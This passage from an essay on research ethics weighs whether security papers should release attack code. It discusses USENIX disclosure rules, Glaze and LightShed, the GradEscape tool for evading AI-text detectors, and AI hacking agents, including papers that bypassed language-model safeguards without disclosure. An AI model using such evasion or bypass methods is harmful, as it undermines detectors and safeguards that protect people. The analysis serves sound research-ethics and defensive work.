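USENIX also asks whether authors should do or publish the research at all. Its 2025 guidelines required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but let them choose how. For 2026, it made a "stakeholder-based" analysis the default. Authors had to identify everyone the work might affect, including companies, the research team and society at large, and describe the possible harms, what they had done to reduce them and which harms remained. They also had to justify doing the research and publishing it separately, and couldn't simply point to a similar paper that had done the same thing. USENIX told authors and reviewers to accept that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

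*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared the 2026 requirements of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject papers over ethics, but only USENIX required both a stakeholder analysis and a list of mitigations from every author.

The guidelines also cover disclosure, which here means telling whoever can fix a vulnerability that it exists. USENIX expects authors to do this as soon as they discover the vulnerability, and may reject a paper if they haven't done it by submission and can't give a convincing reason. USENIX argues that attackers may find the same vulnerability independently, so users may be at risk even if researchers keep quiet. If a vulnerability affects many products, authors may do better to report it through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

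Disclosure requirements are less clear when the flaw is in a language model's safeguards. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. In nine of them, researchers had deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito count this as a disclosure failure, but USENIX's guidelines don't mention such bypasses.

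For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional, though it still strongly encourages one. Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and can ask for more information or reject the paper. USENIX expects established research methods to need little discussion, and wants to reserve detailed discussion for new or substantial risks. One side effect is that authors must explain in the Open Science appendix why they are withholding attack code, but don't have to explain why they are releasing it unless a reviewer asks.

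### Reasons to release

The dispute is older than machine learning. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes two traditional positions. Supporters of full disclosure publish tools and vulnerabilities to force defenders to act, while supporters of responsible disclosure tell the affected party first and publish after allowing time for a fix. Security researchers generally distrust secrecy, and *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports a widely held view that transparency leads to better practices and faster fixes. That view is mostly about whether defenders should hide how their own systems work, so it doesn't settle whether researchers should release finished attack code.

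One reason to release code is that outsiders catch mistakes that reviewers miss. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, a defense against inputs altered slightly to fool a model. IEEE S&P had accepted the Sabre paper, but Carlini found a bug in its evaluation code, and fixing one line reduced the defense's accuracy under attack to 0%. He then found another bug in a modified version of the defense, which he could also fix with one line. Attack papers can contain the same kind of mistake. USENIX's 2027 rules partly address this by letting reviewers see dangerous code in confidence, but the Sabre case suggests that confidential review by a few people is a poor substitute for public release.

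Defenders also need the real attack to test against. Glaze is a free program that makes small changes to artists' images so that AI image generators can't easily copy their style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple methods could get around it. The Glaze team first tested its program against its own version of the attack. It then received the original code and acknowledged in its published response that this code produced better images. If the team had tested a defense only against its own version, the defense might have looked stronger than it was. Earlier, *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used the original code of a different attack to show that the attack had several limitations.

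Neither test needed a public release, though, because both groups of attackers shared their code with the Glaze team directly. Private sharing works less well for researchers the authors don't know, or who start building a defense five years later.

Another argument for release is that withholding doesn't stop capable attackers. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), a paper on attacking one family of language models, defends publishing on the grounds that withholding such findings would leave practitioners unaware of threats that determined adversaries could discover anyway. This is a good reason to publish the paper but a weaker reason to publish the code, since a description is usually enough to warn people. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025), a review of tools that write exploits automatically, raises the option of releasing only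 part of the code, though this would reduce transparency somewhat.

### Reasons to withhold

People who couldn't have written attack code themselves probably gain the most from its release. Hönig and colleagues considered simple attacks riskier than complex ones because people without technical expertise can use them. Happe and Cito worry that anyone who obtains an AI agent can use it on a target whose owner never agreed to a test.

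The usual reply is that defenders are short of experts too. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, 39 listed easing the shortage of professional testers or "democratizing" security as a benefit of their work. A small company could use such an agent to test its own network, but it would then have to fix whatever the agent found, while an attacker needs only one unfixed weakness. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* calls the imbalance of resources between attackers and defenders an inherent problem of dual-use research.

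Some weaknesses also can't be patched after the fact. Hönig and colleagues point out that an artist can't change the protection on an image once someone has downloaded it, so an attack published later may work on every copy already saved. They used this to argue against relying on protection tools at all, but it is also a reason to be careful with the attack. The Glaze team disagrees about the tools, and in its response compares them to virus scanners and spam filters, which are valuable without being future-proof. It says that artists will update their software and protect their images again. That helps with new images and with copies the artist still controls, but not with those a forger already has.

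Finally, a release is hard to undo. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow report that other users had copied 71% of the GitHub projects in their collection of research artifacts at least once. USENIX also requires permanent storage, which makes withdrawing a release even harder.

The harm can grow after release. Happe and Cito note that an AI agent for breaking into systems becomes more dangerous as language models improve, even if its authors never change it. Only two of the 54 papers they reviewed acknowledged this. Seven others discussed better models purely as an improvement, and better models would also help people who use the agents to test their own systems.

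I don't think these arguments support one rule for all attack code.

 

### When no complete defense exists

The phrase "before defenses are deployed" suits ordinary software, where researchers report a flaw, the maker ships an update, and publishing the exploit becomes much less dangerous. With attacks on machine-learning systems, there is often no point at which publishing becomes much safer.

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about their attack before publishing it, and the team responded with version 2.1. Hönig and colleagues say the new version protects against the specific attacks in their paper. The Glaze team was more cautious, writing that the attack's effect still varied quite a bit between styles and artists. Hönig and colleagues had already found that an earlier update was about as ineffective as the version they first studied, and they think the weakness is inherent in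 this kind of protection.

It's unclear whether anyone had "deployed" a defense at that point, because USENIX doesn't specify whether a partial fix counts. If it does, the authors could no longer have used the 2026 exemption. If only a reliable defense counts, they might have been able to withhold their code forever.

It may be more useful to ask whether delaying release would help. A delay of a few months protects people if a fix is coming. If no fix is expected, a delay only postpones the decision, which then depends on how much the code adds for someone who has already read the paper. It adds little if the attack combines standard tools, as Hönig and colleagues' did, and much more if the artifact includes a trained model that would be expensive to recreate. The 2027 wording lets authors make this kind of argument, but it also makes it easier to withhold code indefinitely on a vague claim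 of risk.

### What authors have decided

Most papers on attack agents either came with public code or didn't discuss releasing it. Of the 54 papers Happe and Cito reviewed, 21 came with public code and another six printed the prompts but not the full code. Only four withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons. The other 23 didn't mention availability, an omission that would now get a paper rejected at USENIX Security. Although 57% of the papers mentioned that the work was dual-use, only 15% reported a concrete step to reduce the risk. These papers come from many venues, and most predate the 2026 ethics rules.

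Three papers from USENIX Security itself show how far decisions can differ.

GradEscape, from the 2025 symposium, is a tool for evading detectors of AI-written text, and it worked against two commercial ones. The paper releases the tool publicly to help develop more robust detectors, according to its abstract in papers.cool's *USENIX-Sec.2025*. It also proposes a possible defense. The tool has only 139 million parameters, which is small for a language model, so it should take little compute to run, both for a company improving its detector and for a student trying to get past one.

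*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that removes the protection that Glaze and similar tools add to images. Its Zenodo record, *Lightshed Artifact* (2025), is public, but the files are not. Researchers have to email a request form to the first author, and LightShed's website says that access is for research purposes only. The team says it wants a chance to "co-evolve defenses". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the result was worth publishing because artists need to know they are still at risk, and readers can get that warning from the paper without the code.

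Glaze's developers withheld the code of a defense rather than an attack. They released the program in 2023, before the open science policy, and it is free but not open source, "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", according to Glaze's website. The developers acknowledge on the same page that Glaze is not a permanent solution. Hönig and colleagues report that the developers "were unable to share" a codebase, so Hönig's team tested the finished Windows program and got past its protection. LightShed also took advantage of the wide availability of the protection tools. Withholding the code may have slowed other attackers, but it didn't prevent either of these attacks, and it made independent testing harder.

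Outside USENIX Security, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI systems partly on real vulnerabilities that were not yet public. The researchers reported these privately and withheld the targets, the exploit instructions, the patches and the raw records of what the AI did. But they published anonymized outcomes, from which readers can recompute the overall statistics. They concede that withholding the rest limits anyone's ability to rerun the experiment.

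Some authors release everything and rely on a license to discourage misuse. *DroidBreaker* (2026), on evading Android malware detectors, comes with public attack code, usage guidelines and a license that forbids harmful uses. These give honest users clear terms, but a license is unlikely to deter someone who is already breaking the law by spreading malware. The Mamba paper says that its code is for defensive research only, but the code has an MIT license, which permits almost any use.

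### Artifacts that are unsafe to run

An artifact can harm the person who runs it even if nobody could use it to attack others, and withholding attack code does not reduce this risk. For example, a script that only draws graphs may contain a flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer it runs on.

Rani and Rossow looked for such flaws in 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025, including 510 from USENIX Security. They used static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, and got 132,431 warnings. Such tools raise many false alarms, so the researchers checked by hand five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types of warning.

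Of these 250 warnings, 138 were false alarms. The other 112 (44.8%) were relevant to security, but for 102 of those the researchers could not show that an outsider's input would reach the unsafe code. They recommended cleaning it up as a precaution. The remaining ten (4% of the sample) were a plausible risk if someone reused the artifact. These percentages apply to common types of warning, so they don't measure what share of artifacts is dangerous.

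One of the risky cases was a program that checks specification files, which research groups often share. The program saves its work in a Python format called pickle, and opening a pickle file can run any code its creator put inside. Someone could therefore share an ordinary-looking specification with a malicious saved file and take control when another researcher ran the program. Machine-learning artifacts deserve particular care because the popular library PyTorch uses pickle internally when it loads files. The scanners flagged this general type of weakness in 611 of the 1,388 artifacts, though many of the warnings may be false alarms.

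Rani and Rossow want authors to declare such problems during artifact evaluation or when they publish. They also built an AI agent, SAFE, to separate real problems from false alarms. The best version classified 92.4% of the 250 warnings correctly, but its reported average recall implies that it recognized only about four of the ten plausible risks. A committee could therefore use it to reduce the number of warnings, but not to declare an artifact safe.
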